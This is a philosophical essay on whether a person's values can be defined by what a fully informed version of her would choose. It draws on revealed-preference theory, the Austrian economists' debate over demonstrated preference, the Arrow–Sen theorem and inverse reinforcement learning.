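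Even if one way of informing Ines were clearly the best, it might not settle those conflicts. She wants to help people and to play the violin well, each for its own sake. From the facts, she can learn how many patients she would treat and how well she would play, but not necessarily how much playing is worth how much helping. People who define values by informed choice mostly accept David Hume's view that facts alone never establish what to want for its own sake. If Hume is right, she can't work out how to trade off two basic values from the facts she has now, and it is hard to see why having all the facts would change that. She can adjust her general principles and her reactions to particular cases until they fit together, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium. But someone who trusts her principles more may reach a different answer from someone who trusts her reactions more.

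The definition also doesn't help the idealised Ines decide. Under it, she values whatever she would choose with full information. She already has full information, so to find out what she values she has to work out what she would choose, which is what she was already trying to do. She can escape this circle by simply choosing. But if she could just as easily have chosen something else, her choice makes one option hers without showing that she would have chosen it all along.

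### Who decides how to idealise?

Since the facts don't single out a procedure, the theorist might let Ines choose it. If she trusts the conclusions she reaches when she is calm, rested and arguing with her sister, the theorist should idealise her under those conditions. This makes the result more recognisably hers, and it excludes brainwashing because she would object to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition has this structure. It is a proposal for aiming an advanced AI at what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish they were. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author asked whether the objections to idealised selves apply to this proposal too.

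But Ines may be as torn about how to make up her mind as she is about her career. She can't resolve that by idealising herself, because she is torn about how to idealise herself. Similarly, a club that can't agree on a voting system can't settle the disagreement by voting.

A definite view about how to choose would not be enough either, because it might be mistaken by her own standards. Suppose she trusts calm reflection and then learns that after enough of it she would stop caring about her family. She could reasonably decide that calm reflection is less trustworthy than she thought. But if her present view about procedures determines what she values, she can't correct that view and has to accept that her family doesn't matter. It is also unclear why her wants about how to choose should overrule all her other wants, since they are just wants too.

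Rosati raises a similar difficulty about a person's ideals. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports her as arguing that full information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be, because her ideals may conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu's answer is to treat the ideals as part of her motivations. This is sensible, since wanting to be a more patient person is as much a fact about Ines as her impatience. But the conflict remains within her motivations, and we still need a way to decide whether the ideal or the impatience wins.

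The alternative is to use the procedure Ines would choose if she were idealised. This is circular, because the theorist already needs a procedure to find out what the idealised Ines would choose. The theorist could instead require only that anyone who went through the procedure would endorse it afterwards, but far too many procedures pass that test. If a cult converted Ines, for example, she might be quite sure that the conversion had shown her the truth.

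Adding checks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose ten copies of Ines have to approve each step of her reasoning after thinking about it for a year. We would still have to explain why we didn't require a hundred copies or a thousand years, and whether the copies' own reasoning needs checking. In practice people stop when further checking isn't worth the effort, which is reasonable for someone looking for good advice. But effort can't justify a stopping point in a definition of her values, because nobody has to carry out the procedure. We need a reason why the result at that point is what she values, when a longer process might have overturned it. As with Enoch's watch, the reason can't be accuracy, since there is nothing for the result to match.

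Rosati also doubts that a person must care what such a distant version of herself wants. For example, the idealised self needs to empathise with her friends to understand how much it hurts them when she points out their faults. The actual person may have no empathy and may be unmoved by advice that rests on it. In a comparison of Rosati's that Norlin reports, someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. Norlin treats whether real people would care as an empirical question, and they probably differ. Someone who distrusts her own coldness might be glad of the advice. Rosati allows, in a passage Shemmer quotes, that the informed standpoint can have authority if it "speaks to those concerns that led us to seek" it.

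### How much agreement is enough?

Many of these arguments assume that the idealised self must rank every life precisely, but a defender can ask for only rough comparisons. Suppose the idealised self can't tell whether life X is better than Y, or whether Y is better than Z, but is sure that X is better than Z. It could give each life two points for every comparison the life wins and one for every comparison too close to call. X then gets three points, Y two and Z one, so the rough judgements produce an ordering.

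Ranking the lives by points works well if they differ in some respect that the idealised self can only partly detect, such as how satisfying they feel, because the points are then evidence of that difference. The points are harder to justify if the idealised self's judgements are what make one life better than another. It never judged X to be better than Y, and if Z had not been among the lives, X and Y would have had one point each. On that view, it seems more honest to leave X and Y unranked.

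Another hope is that the different procedures would converge on the same answer, which is plausible for some questions. If several idealised selves remember the same meal exactly as Ines experienced it, they should agree about how much she enjoyed it, whatever their own tastes are. But even if Ines knew that a serial killer's life would be the most satisfying one open to her, she could still reject it. So agreement about what the lives are like doesn't guarantee agreement about which one to choose, and nobody has shown that fully informed versions of a person would generally agree on that. Experiments on how information changes choices can't settle this, because their subjects learn only a few facts.

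It may not matter if some questions about what Ines would choose have no answer. Plenty of men are definitely bald, even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Shemmer's own requirement allows for some unanswered questions, since he sees no reason to expect a theory to single out one of several states of affairs that could each be part of someone's good. However the idealised Ines got her information, she would hardly choose a life of constant pain that achieved nothing. A critic could rightly answer that a procedure can give the right result in easy cases and fail in hard ones. The defender can accept this and say that Ines values one option over another when all her acceptable idealised selves would choose it, and that her values are indefinite where those selves disagree.

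How much the idealised selves agree depends heavily on which ones count as "acceptable". They will agree on almost nothing if the theorist includes selves produced by cults and head injuries, but their agreement is worthless if the theorist excludes every self with an unwelcome opinion. Still, excluding the obvious cases is much easier than finding the single correct procedure, and the remaining selves may agree about some options and not others.

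Suppose Ines cares about two features of a career: how much craft it involves and how useful it is to other people. Her idealised self learns every fact about all four offers, but the order in which it learns about music and law has a lasting effect. If it learns about music first, it comes to care twice as much about craft as about usefulness, and if it learns about law first, the reverse. Both versions end up knowing the same facts. The numbers are invented for illustration.

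| Option | Craft | Usefulness | Total if music comes first | Total if law comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 7 | 8 | 22 | 23 |
| Law | 3 | 7 | 13 | 17 |
| Music | 8 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Warehouse | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The total for medicine if music comes first is 2 × 7 + 8 = 22, and the others work the same way. Both versions choose medicine, and both put the warehouse last. But the version that learned about music first prefers music to law, and the version that learned about law first prefers law to music. If these are the only acceptable idealised selves, Ines has a definite first choice and no definite second choice. (Whether this leaves her with a preferential gap between law and music or only with an unanswered question depends on what such disagreements amount to, which is a separate matter.)

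Her first choice, medicine, is also much harder to change. Her ranking of law and music depends on which feature matters more to her, so even a slight effect of learning order can reverse it. Music overtakes medicine only if craft matters more than six times as much as usefulness, and law never overtakes medicine, because medicine scores higher on both features.

This depends on medicine being a strong option. If medicine scored 5 on each feature, its total would be 15 in either case. The idealised self that learned about music first would choose music, with 18, and the one that learned about law first would choose law, with 17. The two selves would know the same facts but disagree even about their top choice.

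## What does one fully informed choice leave open?

Suppose there is one correct way to inform Ines and that, once informed, she would definitely choose medicine. If her values are whatever she would choose, then she values medicine most. Her choice shows much less about how she values law, music and the warehouse.

### Counting the rankings that fit

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank four options without ties. If Ines has one of these rankings and chooses medicine, medicine must be at the top, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders for the other three. In general, n options have n! rankings without ties, and one choice leaves (n − 1)! of them. With ten options, one choice leaves 362,880 of the 3,628,800 rankings.

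Four options form six pairs, and her choice settles the three that include medicine. Ten options form 45 pairs, and a choice settles nine. A choice from n options settles 2/n of the pairs, so the share shrinks as the number of options grows. Under the proposal, a fully informed agent is supposed to consider every life open to it, so its choice would settle only a small share of the pairs.

If ties are possible, there are 75 complete and transitive rankings of the four offers, and 26 of them fit her choice of medicine. One of these ranks all four as equally good, in which case she just picked one. Her choice also fits a preference relation that puts medicine above each of the other three but doesn't rank those three against each other, not even as equally good. No utility function could represent that relation.

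### Demonstrated preference and its cost

Economists of the Austrian school have argued for decades about how much a choice shows. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Rothbard (1956) gave the name "demonstrated preference" to the principle that we can deduce people's preferences from what they choose. If a man spends five dollars on a shirt, he preferred the shirt to anything else he could have done with the money, but we don't learn how he ranked the other options against each other. Rothbard wrote that an action reveals only "part of a man's preference scale at that time".

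He contrasted this with the economist Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, which uses many choices to map a person's whole scale. That works only if the scale stays the same from one choice to the next, and he saw no reason to assume it does. Someone whose ranking changes between Monday and Tuesday may be consistent on both days. He also dismissed questionnaires about imaginary choices, because people may lie or may value things differently when they are actually choosing.

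But economists, including Austrian ones, also use the concept of opportunity cost, the value of the best option an agent gives up. When Ines chooses medicine, its opportunity cost is the value of whichever of the other three options she ranks highest. Six rankings fit her choice, and law comes second in two of them, music in two and the warehouse in two. Her choice therefore shows that medicine had an opportunity cost, but not which option she ranks second.

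James Buchanan argued in *Cost and Choice* (1969) that cost exists only in the mind of the person choosing and nobody else can measure it. He adds in the preface that cost must be speculative, since someone who turns an option down never finds out what it would have been like. The idealised Ines doesn't have this problem, because she knows how every life would go. But she could know exactly what law and music would be like without ranking one above the other.

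### Nozick's objection

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *On Austrian methodology* (1977) that the Austrians could not have both ideas. He took them to hold that preference makes no sense apart from an actual choice. If Ines had turned down only one offer, that offer would be the cost and there would be nothing to compare. But she turned down three, and to say which was best, we have to compare options she didn't choose. If preference makes no sense apart from choice, then neither does that comparison or the cost that depends on it.

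The man who buys the shirt had a second-best use for his money only if the uses he rejected have an order, known or unknown, and Nozick's point was that the Austrians had no right to assume one. Megger (2024), in *Demonstrated preference in the Austrian economic analysis*, reads Rothbard as assuming that there was a second-best use without asking what it was. One could reply that nobody needs to know which use came second. That is fine for an economist who only needs the fact that the man gave something up, but it still assumes that the rejected uses have an order.

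Walter Block, another Austrian, defined preference in a 1999 reply to a different critic, Bryan Caplan, who had pointed out that we know from introspection that we have preferences we never act on. Block replied that these are only wishes, and that a preference in the technical sense is the ranking of ends on which an action is based. This definition doesn't remove Nozick's difficulty. If the ranking behind Ines's action includes the order of law and music, it contains more than her action demonstrates. If it doesn't, medicine may have no definite opportunity cost.

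David Gordon gives a more modest defence in the Mises Institute's *Misunderstanding Demonstrated Preference*. He says that the doctrine is about the choice a person faces at a particular time, not about what the word "preference" means. In one sense, he says, he would "prefer" a world in which everyone shared his view of how to organise society, but that sense has no place in Austrian economics. This answers the objection as Nozick stated it, because comparisons between unchosen options can still make sense. But Gordon thereby concedes that those comparisons must be based on something other than the choice.

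Nozick's other objection applies to first place as well as second. Under the law of diminishing marginal utility, each additional unit of a good is worth less to a person than the one before. The law requires interchangeable units, and Wysocki (2021), in *The problem of indifference and homogeneity in Austrian economics*, agrees with Nozick that units are interchangeable only if someone is indifferent between them. But Rothbard had said that action can never demonstrate indifference, because every choice shows a definite preference. Block answered that indifference belongs to psychology, not economics. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, in *Must Austrians Embrace Indifference* (2005), found the existing answers largely correct but not fully clear, and agreed that indifference cannot explain why someone does one thing rather than another.

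Wysocki, who defends a version of Hoppe's view, separates choosing from preferring. In an example that Block (2024) reports and disputes, a parent wants to save each of two sons as much as the other and picks one. I think Wysocki is right about this case. It would be strange to conclude that the parent loved the rescued son more, even if the parent knew every relevant fact. If Wysocki is right, even the claim that Ines strictly prefers medicine needs support besides her choice.

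### Completeness as an axiom

In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) set out the theory in first-order logic and state every premise. The Block among them is the same Walter Block. They also used a computer to verify that a model satisfies all the axioms, which proves that the axioms are consistent.

In their system, an agent demonstrates a preference for one end over another by acting for the first when an action aimed at the second is available. They describe the record of a single choice as a star. If we draw the ends as points and the demonstrated preferences as arrows, every arrow starts at the chosen end, so no arrow joins two unchosen ends.

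The agent's full ranking is a separate item in the theory. One axiom requires it to contain every preference the agent demonstrates, and others make it transitive and asymmetric. A further axiom requires that, for any two different ends on the menu, the agent prefers one to the other, which makes the ranking complete and rules out ties. Komendarczyk and colleagues call completeness their clearest example of a hidden premise, because for ends the agent never chooses it is "an idealisation that no finite choice history could certify".

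Even many further choices would not fill in the star, because an agent performs only one action at a time and the theory follows Rothbard in letting the ranking change from one moment to the next. If Ines chose law over music tomorrow, that would demonstrate how she ranks them tomorrow, but she might rank them the other way today.

Their example is Robinson Crusoe, who at one point can forage, fish from the shore, build a net or build a boat. He builds the boat. The boat and the net both serve the same end, capital, so choosing between them demonstrates nothing about his ends. His choice does demonstrate that he prefers capital to subsistence, which foraging would have given him, and to a catch from the shore, but not how he ranks subsistence against the catch. Komendarczyk and colleagues therefore construct two versions of Crusoe whose actions and opportunities are exactly the same throughout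 their lives. One ranks the catch above subsistence at that moment and the other ranks it below, so when they build the boat, the best alternative the first gives up is a catch and the best alternative the second gives up is subsistence.

The proof that Crusoe gives up at least one end requires only that he performs a single action, that each action has a single end, and that he could have pursued a different end. The proof that exactly one of the ends he gives up is the opportunity cost also uses the completeness axiom. Nozick was therefore right that the concept of opportunity cost requires a ranking of unchosen options, at least if every choice among three or more ends is to have one definite opportunity cost.

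Stating the axiom doesn't show that it is true of anyone. Komendarczyk and colleagues treat the ranking as a tool for interpreting what people do, as Mises treated what he called the scale of values. They do not claim that it exists in Crusoe's head before he acts. But the two Crusoes do the same things, so their conduct doesn't favour one interpretation over the other.

### Is the rest of the ranking hidden or missing?

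Ines's choice of medicine doesn't show how she ranks law against music. She may have a ranking that this choice doesn't reveal, or there may be no fact about how she ranks them, because preference consists only in choice and she hasn't chosen between them. A hidden ranking is easy to accept if informed choices only reveal values, but harder to explain if they constitute values.

Megger quotes the economist Michal Kvasnička, who thought Rothbard may have meant that we can know nothing about preferences beyond what action demonstrates, but wrote as if there were nothing more to know. Megger rejects the claim that undemonstrated preferences don't exist, partly because of introspection and partly because the Austrians' own concepts depend on them. He is also unconvinced that their uncertainty is a reason for economists to ignore them, since demonstrated preferences are uncertain too. For example,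 an onlooker who knew nothing about Christianity would see a baptism as someone pouring water on a child's head.

In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) argue that mentalism fits scientific practice better than behaviourism does. Behaviourists hold that preferences and beliefs, as they appear in social science, are only ways of redescribing behaviour. Mentalists hold that they are real phenomena which, like electrons, we can't observe directly.

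The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects to defining preferences by choices because we can infer an agent's preferences from its choices only if we know what it believes. The man with the glass of petrol is an example. This objection has little force against defining values by fully informed choice, since a fully informed agent's beliefs match the facts. The remaining problem is that a single choice, even when all the agent's beliefs are correct, involves too few comparisons to define its values.

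In *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, Clarke (2016) imagines Eve, who would choose lobster whenever it is on the menu, and steak over salad when it isn't. On his choice-based account, an economist who says that Eve prefers steak to salad is describing in shorthand what she would choose in various circumstances, including ones that never arise. A choice-based theorist can therefore say that Eve ranks steak above salad even if she always gets lobster, provided that choices from other menus count too.

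Clarke argues that a preference in an economic model can stand for a pattern of choices without being a preference in the ordinary sense, just as a blue line on a map can stand for a motorway without motorways being blue lines. He does not think that ordinary preferences are nothing but choices. He defends this use of "preference" only for economics as a descriptive science, and one of his examples shows why extending it to values would be risky. Adam sometimes compulsively buys kitchenware, although he has no use for it, gets no pleasure from it and would much rather rent films. A model that gives him a stronger preference for kitchenware than he really has may predict his shopping well, but it would be a poor account of what he values. Telling him more about kitchenware might not stop him buying it.

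Another obstacle to borrowing Clarke's definition is that it counts only circumstances in which Eve keeps her actual ordinary preferences. He accepts that he therefore cannot reduce preferences to choices. Full information may well change an agent's preferences, and the definition would then exclude the choice the proposal relies on.

Mentalism makes a hidden ranking possible but doesn't guarantee one. In the earlier example with scores for craft and usefulness, medicine is best unless craft matters vastly more to Ines than usefulness, but the order of law and music depends on whether craft or usefulness matters more to her. She could easily be sure that craft doesn't matter vastly more and still have no view about which matters more. Her choice of medicine would then be informed, definite and carefully reasoned, but nothing in her mind would settle the order of law and music.

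### When second place matters

As long as Ines can have medicine for certain, and nobody else has a say, the rest of the ranking doesn't affect what she should do. If the medical school withdraws its offer, a full ranking still determines which of the three remaining offers she should take, but the fact that she would have chosen medicine does not. A theorist could ask her idealised self to choose again from those three, but then the definition would depend on more than one choice.

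An agent who is uncertain about outcomes needs to rank the options below the best one, even when the best one is available. Ines's idealised self knows whether she would pass her medical exams or fail and end up in the warehouse, but the actual Ines doesn't. If medicine has a utility of 1 and the warehouse a utility of 0, she should try medicine only if her chance of passing is greater than the utility of law. With an even chance of passing, she should take law if its utility is 0.9 and try medicine if it is 0.1. Her informed choice of medicine over law is consistent with both utilities, and so would be a complete ordinal ranking, so she couldn't decide from either alone.

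Compromise also depends on the lower ranks. If two people want different things and must settle on one, it helps to know what each would accept instead. The same is true of Ines's two idealised selves, one of whom chose music and the other law when medicine scored only 5 on each feature. Their choices alone give no reason to suggest medicine. But medicine's total of 15 puts it second for both, ahead of law (13) for the self who chose music and ahead of music (12) for the self who chose law, so it is a natural compromise. If medicine scored 3 on each feature, its total would be 9. Both selves would make the same choices as before, but each would prefer the other's choice to medicine.

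## What further choices would reveal the whole ranking?

Ines's choice of medicine does not reveal how she ranks law, music and the warehouse, so the natural next step is to ask her idealised self more questions. Rothbard distrusted this method because a person's ranking may change between one choice and the next. His objection is weaker when the choices are hypothetical, since we can ask what the idealised Ines would choose from each of several menus at the same moment. But the proposal must then define her values by a choice function, a rule that assigns to each menu what she would choose from it, rather than by a single choice.

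### Removing options or pairing them

One procedure removes whatever she chooses and asks again. She takes medicine from the four offers, then law from the remaining three, then music from the last two, which leaves the warehouse at the bottom. Three choices rank four options, and n − 1 choices rank n options. (This assumes that withdrawing medicine doesn't change how she ranks the rest.)

Another procedure offers her every pair. This takes n(n − 1)/2 choices, so ten options take 45 choices instead of nine.

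The extra choices let us test whether her answers are consistent. Removing options one at a time cannot test this. She has four possible answers at first, then three, then two, which makes 24 possible sequences. Each sequence matches exactly one of the 24 rankings without ties, given by the order in which the options are removed. The procedure would therefore produce a ranking even if she had none and picked at random.

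With pairs, she faces six questions with two possible answers each, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. Only 24 of them fit a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as choosing law over music, music over the warehouse, and the warehouse over law. Someone who picked at random would produce a cycle five times out of eight.

Consistent answers about pairs don't guarantee consistent choices from longer menus. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) describes a shopper who prefers apples to bananas, kiwis and dates, finds bananas and kiwis equally good, and prefers both to dates. These answers form a complete and transitive ranking with dates at the bottom. But when offered all four fruits, the shopper is willing to take either apples or dates, which the ranking doesn't explain.

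### Samuelson's weak axiom

Bossert and Suzumura (2007) trace the study of what many choices reveal to consumer theory, and in particular to Samuelson's work from 1938 onwards. Samuelson's condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, was that someone who selects one batch of goods over another does not also select the second over the first.

Suppose bread and milk cost £1 each on Monday. A shopper buys four loaves and two pints for £6, when two loaves and four pints would have cost the same. On Tuesday milk costs £2, and the shopper buys two loaves and four pints for £10, when Monday's basket would have cost £8. The shopper could afford both baskets on each day but chose a different one each time, so no single ranking without ties explains both purchases.

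The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, so it can miss a cycle through three or more. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom also rules out these longer cycles. Economists need it because they see only choices from the menus that prices and incomes create. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference* notes that social scientists don't have the resources to observe choices from every relevant menu.

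*Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) shows when a partial record of weak and strict preferences can be extended to a complete ranking that is convex, meaning that a mixture of two options is never worse than the worse of the two. It also gives an efficient way to check this. If a record passes, the agent could have a complete ranking that fits it, but several different rankings may fit, and the agent may not have any of them.

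### The Arrow–Sen theorem

If we can ask what the agent would choose from every menu, the weak axiom is enough to guarantee that its choices fit a complete ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved this in 1959, and Amartya Sen developed the result in 1971. The options can be anything, not just goods to buy.

Take a finite set of options. For every menu A that contains at least one of them, the choice function gives a set c(A) of acceptable options, meaning those the agent would be willing to take. The set c(A) must contain at least one option, and it may contain several. Sen's two consistency conditions concern a menu A and a longer menu B that includes everything in A:

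- Alpha: if an option is acceptable on B and belongs to A, it is acceptable on A.
- Beta: if two options are both acceptable on A, then on B either both are acceptable or neither is.

If Ines would take medicine from all four offers, alpha requires that she would still take it when the only offers are medicine and law. If law and music are both acceptable to her when they are the only offers, beta requires that adding a third offer never makes one acceptable without the other. When the choice function covers every menu, alpha and beta together are equivalent to the weak axiom. For sets of acceptable options, the weak axiom requires that if x is acceptable on some menu that contains y, then x is also acceptable on any menu that contains x and on which y is acceptable.

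According to the theorem, a choice function satisfies these conditions if and only if there is a complete and transitive ranking such that, on every menu, the acceptable options are exactly those that are at least as good as everything else on the menu. Only one ranking fits, because the choices from pairs determine it.

The proof begins by defining a ranking in which x is at least as good as y if x is acceptable when the menu is just x and y. This ranking is complete because at least one option in every pair must be acceptable.

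To prove transitivity, suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z. At least one of the three must be acceptable when all of them are on the menu.

1. If y is acceptable there, alpha makes y acceptable on the pair of x and y. So is x, by assumption, and beta then makes x acceptable on the menu of three.
2. If z is acceptable there, the same reasoning about y and z makes y acceptable on the menu of three, and step 1 then does the same for x.
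3. So x is acceptable on the menu of three in every case. By alpha it is acceptable on the pair of x and z, which means that x is at least as good as z.

It remains to show that the ranking explains choices from longer menus. If x is acceptable on a menu, then by alpha it is acceptable against each other option there, so x is at least as good as all of them. Conversely, suppose x is at least as good as everything on the menu, and let y be any option acceptable there. By alpha, y is acceptable on the pair of x and y. So is x, because it is at least as good as y. By beta, x is then acceptable on the whole menu.

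The argument uses menus of three only to prove transitivity. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, points out that the choice function therefore needs to cover only every pair and every triple. For Ines's four offers, that means ten of the eleven menus with more than one option, and for ten options, 165 of 1,013.

### Where the completeness comes from

The ranking in the theorem is complete only because the choice function must select at least one option from every pair. If Ines has a preferential gap between law and music, she may be willing to take either. She then counts as indifferent under the definition of the ranking, just as she would if she thought them equally good.

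Beta can expose some gaps. Schenone gives another example, in which a traveller would choose Amsterdam over Brussels but would accept either option when choosing between Korea and one of the cities. From all three, the traveller would accept Amsterdam or Korea. This violates beta, because Brussels and Korea are both acceptable when they are the only options, but only Korea remains acceptable when Amsterdam is added. Someone might choose this way if they have a gap between Korea and each city and avoid any option that is worse than another on the menu.

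Such an agent still chooses by a preference relation. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) reports that Sen proved a weaker pair of conditions, alpha and gamma, is enough for some preference relation to explain an agent's choices, with the agent taking any option to which it prefers nothing else. Gamma requires that an option acceptable on each of two menus is still acceptable when the menus are combined. The traveller satisfies both conditions. Adding beta makes the preference relation a complete and transitive ranking.

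If there are few options, there may be no third option that reveals the gap. For example, beta can't be tested when the only options are law and music. Adding £100 to one offer could still reveal the gap, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this test is controversial because it presupposes how the agent values the bonus.

### Seeing only one choice at a time

So far, we have assumed that the observer learns every option Ines would be willing to take. Usually an observer sees only the one she takes. If she picks law over music, she may prefer law, or she may think the two equally good.

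This loses a lot of information. Suppose we remove options one at a time, and she takes medicine, then law, then music. If ties are possible, each option may be strictly better than the next or exactly as good, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete rankings fit her choices instead of one. Offering her pairs doesn't solve the problem either. The 40 cyclic patterns no longer prove that she is inconsistent, because she could be indifferent among all the options in the cycle. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016) point out in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that a preference relation that ranks everything equally fits any choices, if we require only that the agent never takes an option when a better one is available.

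Gorno (2019), in *Revealed preference and identification*, studies agents who select some of their best options but not necessarily all of them. He finds that this makes preferences much harder to recover, but gives sufficient conditions on the possible preferences and the menus for recovering them. The choices themselves cannot establish these conditions. Nishimura and colleagues, for example, rule out universal indifference by assuming that some options are objectively better than others, as when one basket contains more of every good.

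If the idealised Ines told us which options she finds equally good, the definition would rely on her reports as well as her choices. She would also have to know whether she was indifferent between two options or had a gap in her preferences.

### Finitely many questions about infinitely many options

Comparing six pairs is enough to rank four offers, but a fully informed agent might have to compare infinitely many possible lives. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) shows that finite data can mislead in such cases, even when the agent never makes a mistake. In the paper's example, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the subject always prefers the larger number. An experimenter works through a list of all pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1.

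Suppose the subject's preferences are continuous, so that tiny changes in the options never cause a sudden reversal. The answers to the entire infinite list would then imply that 1 is at least as good as 0. But after any finite number of questions, some continuous ranking fits every answer and puts 0 strictly above 1. If the largest fraction the experimenter has asked about is 0.999, for example, the ranking can rise steadily up to 0.999 and then fall so steeply that 1 ranks below 0.

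In a later version of the paper, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2020), Chambers and colleagues find conditions under which this doesn't happen. The main one is local strictness, which means that whenever x is at least as good as y, some option very close to x is strictly better than some option very close to y. Under this and some technical conditions, every ranking that fits the data approaches the true one as the data grow, even though the experimenter sees only one choice from each pair. They also allow for subjects who make mistakes, provided they choose the better option more often than not.

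Money satisfies local strictness because adding a penny always gives a nearby option that is better. Ines's four offers do not satisfy it, because no other offer on the list is close to medicine. If each offer came with an adjustable sum of money, the condition would be plausible, and the observer could also detect indifference between law and music by seeing whether an extra penny decides her choice.

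### Measuring strength of preference

None of this shows how much Ines prefers one option to another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem suggests a way to measure this with lotteries. We assign the best option, medicine, a utility of 1 and the worst, the warehouse, a utility of 0. To find the utility of law, we offer Ines a choice between law for certain and a lottery that yields medicine with probability p and otherwise the warehouse. The lottery's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. So if she finds law exactly as good as the lottery when p is 0.9, the utility of law is 0.9.

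An observer can find this probability by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. If she prefers law to a 50% lottery, the observer offers her 75%, then 87.5% if she still prefers law, and lowers the probability whenever she takes the lottery. After seven choices, the observer knows the probability to within one percentage point.

Suppose her cousin Theo also ranks medicine above law, law above music, and music above the warehouse. He would make the same choice as Ines from every menu of certain outcomes. But their utilities might be different:

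| Option | Ines | Theo |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1 | 1 |
| Law | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Music | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Warehouse | 0 | 0 |

Offered law for certain or an even chance of medicine and the warehouse, Ines takes law, since 0.9 is more than 0.5, and Theo takes the gamble, since 0.3 is less. They also differ when the gamble is between medicine and music, which is worth 0.6 to both of them. (The numbers may reflect attitudes to risk as well as how much each of them likes law. Choices between lotteries alone don't separate the two.)

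Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare several kinds of evidence about what an agent wants. As the theorem implies, preferences between lotteries reveal cardinal utility, whereas error-free comparisons of certain outcomes reveal only their order. More surprisingly, a person who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. In a common model of error, the probability of choosing x over y is

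exp(βu(x)) / (exp(βu(x)) + exp(βu(y)))

where β measures how reliable the person is. Mistakes are more frequent when the options are close in utility, so their frequency shows how close the options are. Someone who chooses medicine over law 73% of the time, and law over the warehouse 95% of the time, has a gap in utility between law and the warehouse about three times as large as the gap between medicine and law. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the errors.

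The idealised Ines makes no errors of reasoning, so she provides no evidence of this sort. She doesn't provide the evidence from gambles either, because she knows how each gamble will turn out. Suppose we offer her a ticket that yields medicine if a ball drawn from an urn is red and the warehouse otherwise, and 90 of the 100 balls are red. She knows which ball will be drawn, so to her the ticket is simply medicine or the warehouse, and her choice shows only how she ranks that outcome against law. Idealising her therefore removes both kinds of evidence about strength of preference, and her choices determine only the order of the options.

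### Could the idealised self still face a gamble?

One reply is that some outcomes depend on objective chance. Even Railton's ideally informed physicist can give only the probability that a uranium sample will decay at a certain rate. If the lottery depends on radioactive decay, the idealised Ines could know every present fact and every law of nature and still face a gamble.

Whether this works depends on what full information includes. If it includes facts about the future, Ines knows whether the atom will decay. A theorist could limit it to facts that are settled when she chooses, but many events in her possible lives presumably also depend on chance, so she would no longer know how each life would go. It would also be odd if she had definite strengths of preference only because physics happens to be indeterministic. She might care about law nearly as much as medicine even in a deterministic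 world.

The other reply is that the idealised self chooses on behalf of the actual Ines, who doesn't know whether she would pass her medical exams. On Railton's version, the idealised self considers what it would want if it were in her position, including her ignorance. But if we simply ask what she should do, the idealised self can use what it knows. It will recommend medicine if she is going to pass and law if she is going to fail, without using probabilities in either case.

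To get a probability from the idealised self, we would have to ask it for a rule that Ines could follow without knowing what it knows, such as the lowest chance of passing at which she should choose medicine. If its answer is 90%, law has a utility of 0.9. A good adviser could answer this question, but the idealised self would have to set aside some of what it knows and decide how cautious to be. If it adopts the actual Ines's attitude to risk, the definition relies on an attitude that has not been idealised. If it uses its own, it is unclear where that attitude came from, since it never faces any risk.

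So the reply can supply cardinal utilities, but they come from informed preferences about how to choose in ignorance. The original proposal was only about what an agent would choose if it knew everything.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem for artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a series of states by taking actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees the agent's behaviour and tries to work out the reward function. The aim is often to train a machine from human demonstrations when nobody can write the reward function down.

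In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced algorithms for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. They found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere, which corresponds to indifference among all options. They suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule is convenient, but behaviour alone gives no reason to think that the agent's preferences are that strong.

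Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They represent a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, the same behaviour could come from someone who is good at getting what she wants, or from someone who wants the opposite and is equally bad at getting it.

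Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, fails. For any reasonable account of a person, the account that reverses both her rewards and her planner is about as simple. Some absurd accounts are even simpler, such as one that rewards her for whatever she does. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about people's values or rationality that no observation of behaviour can supply.

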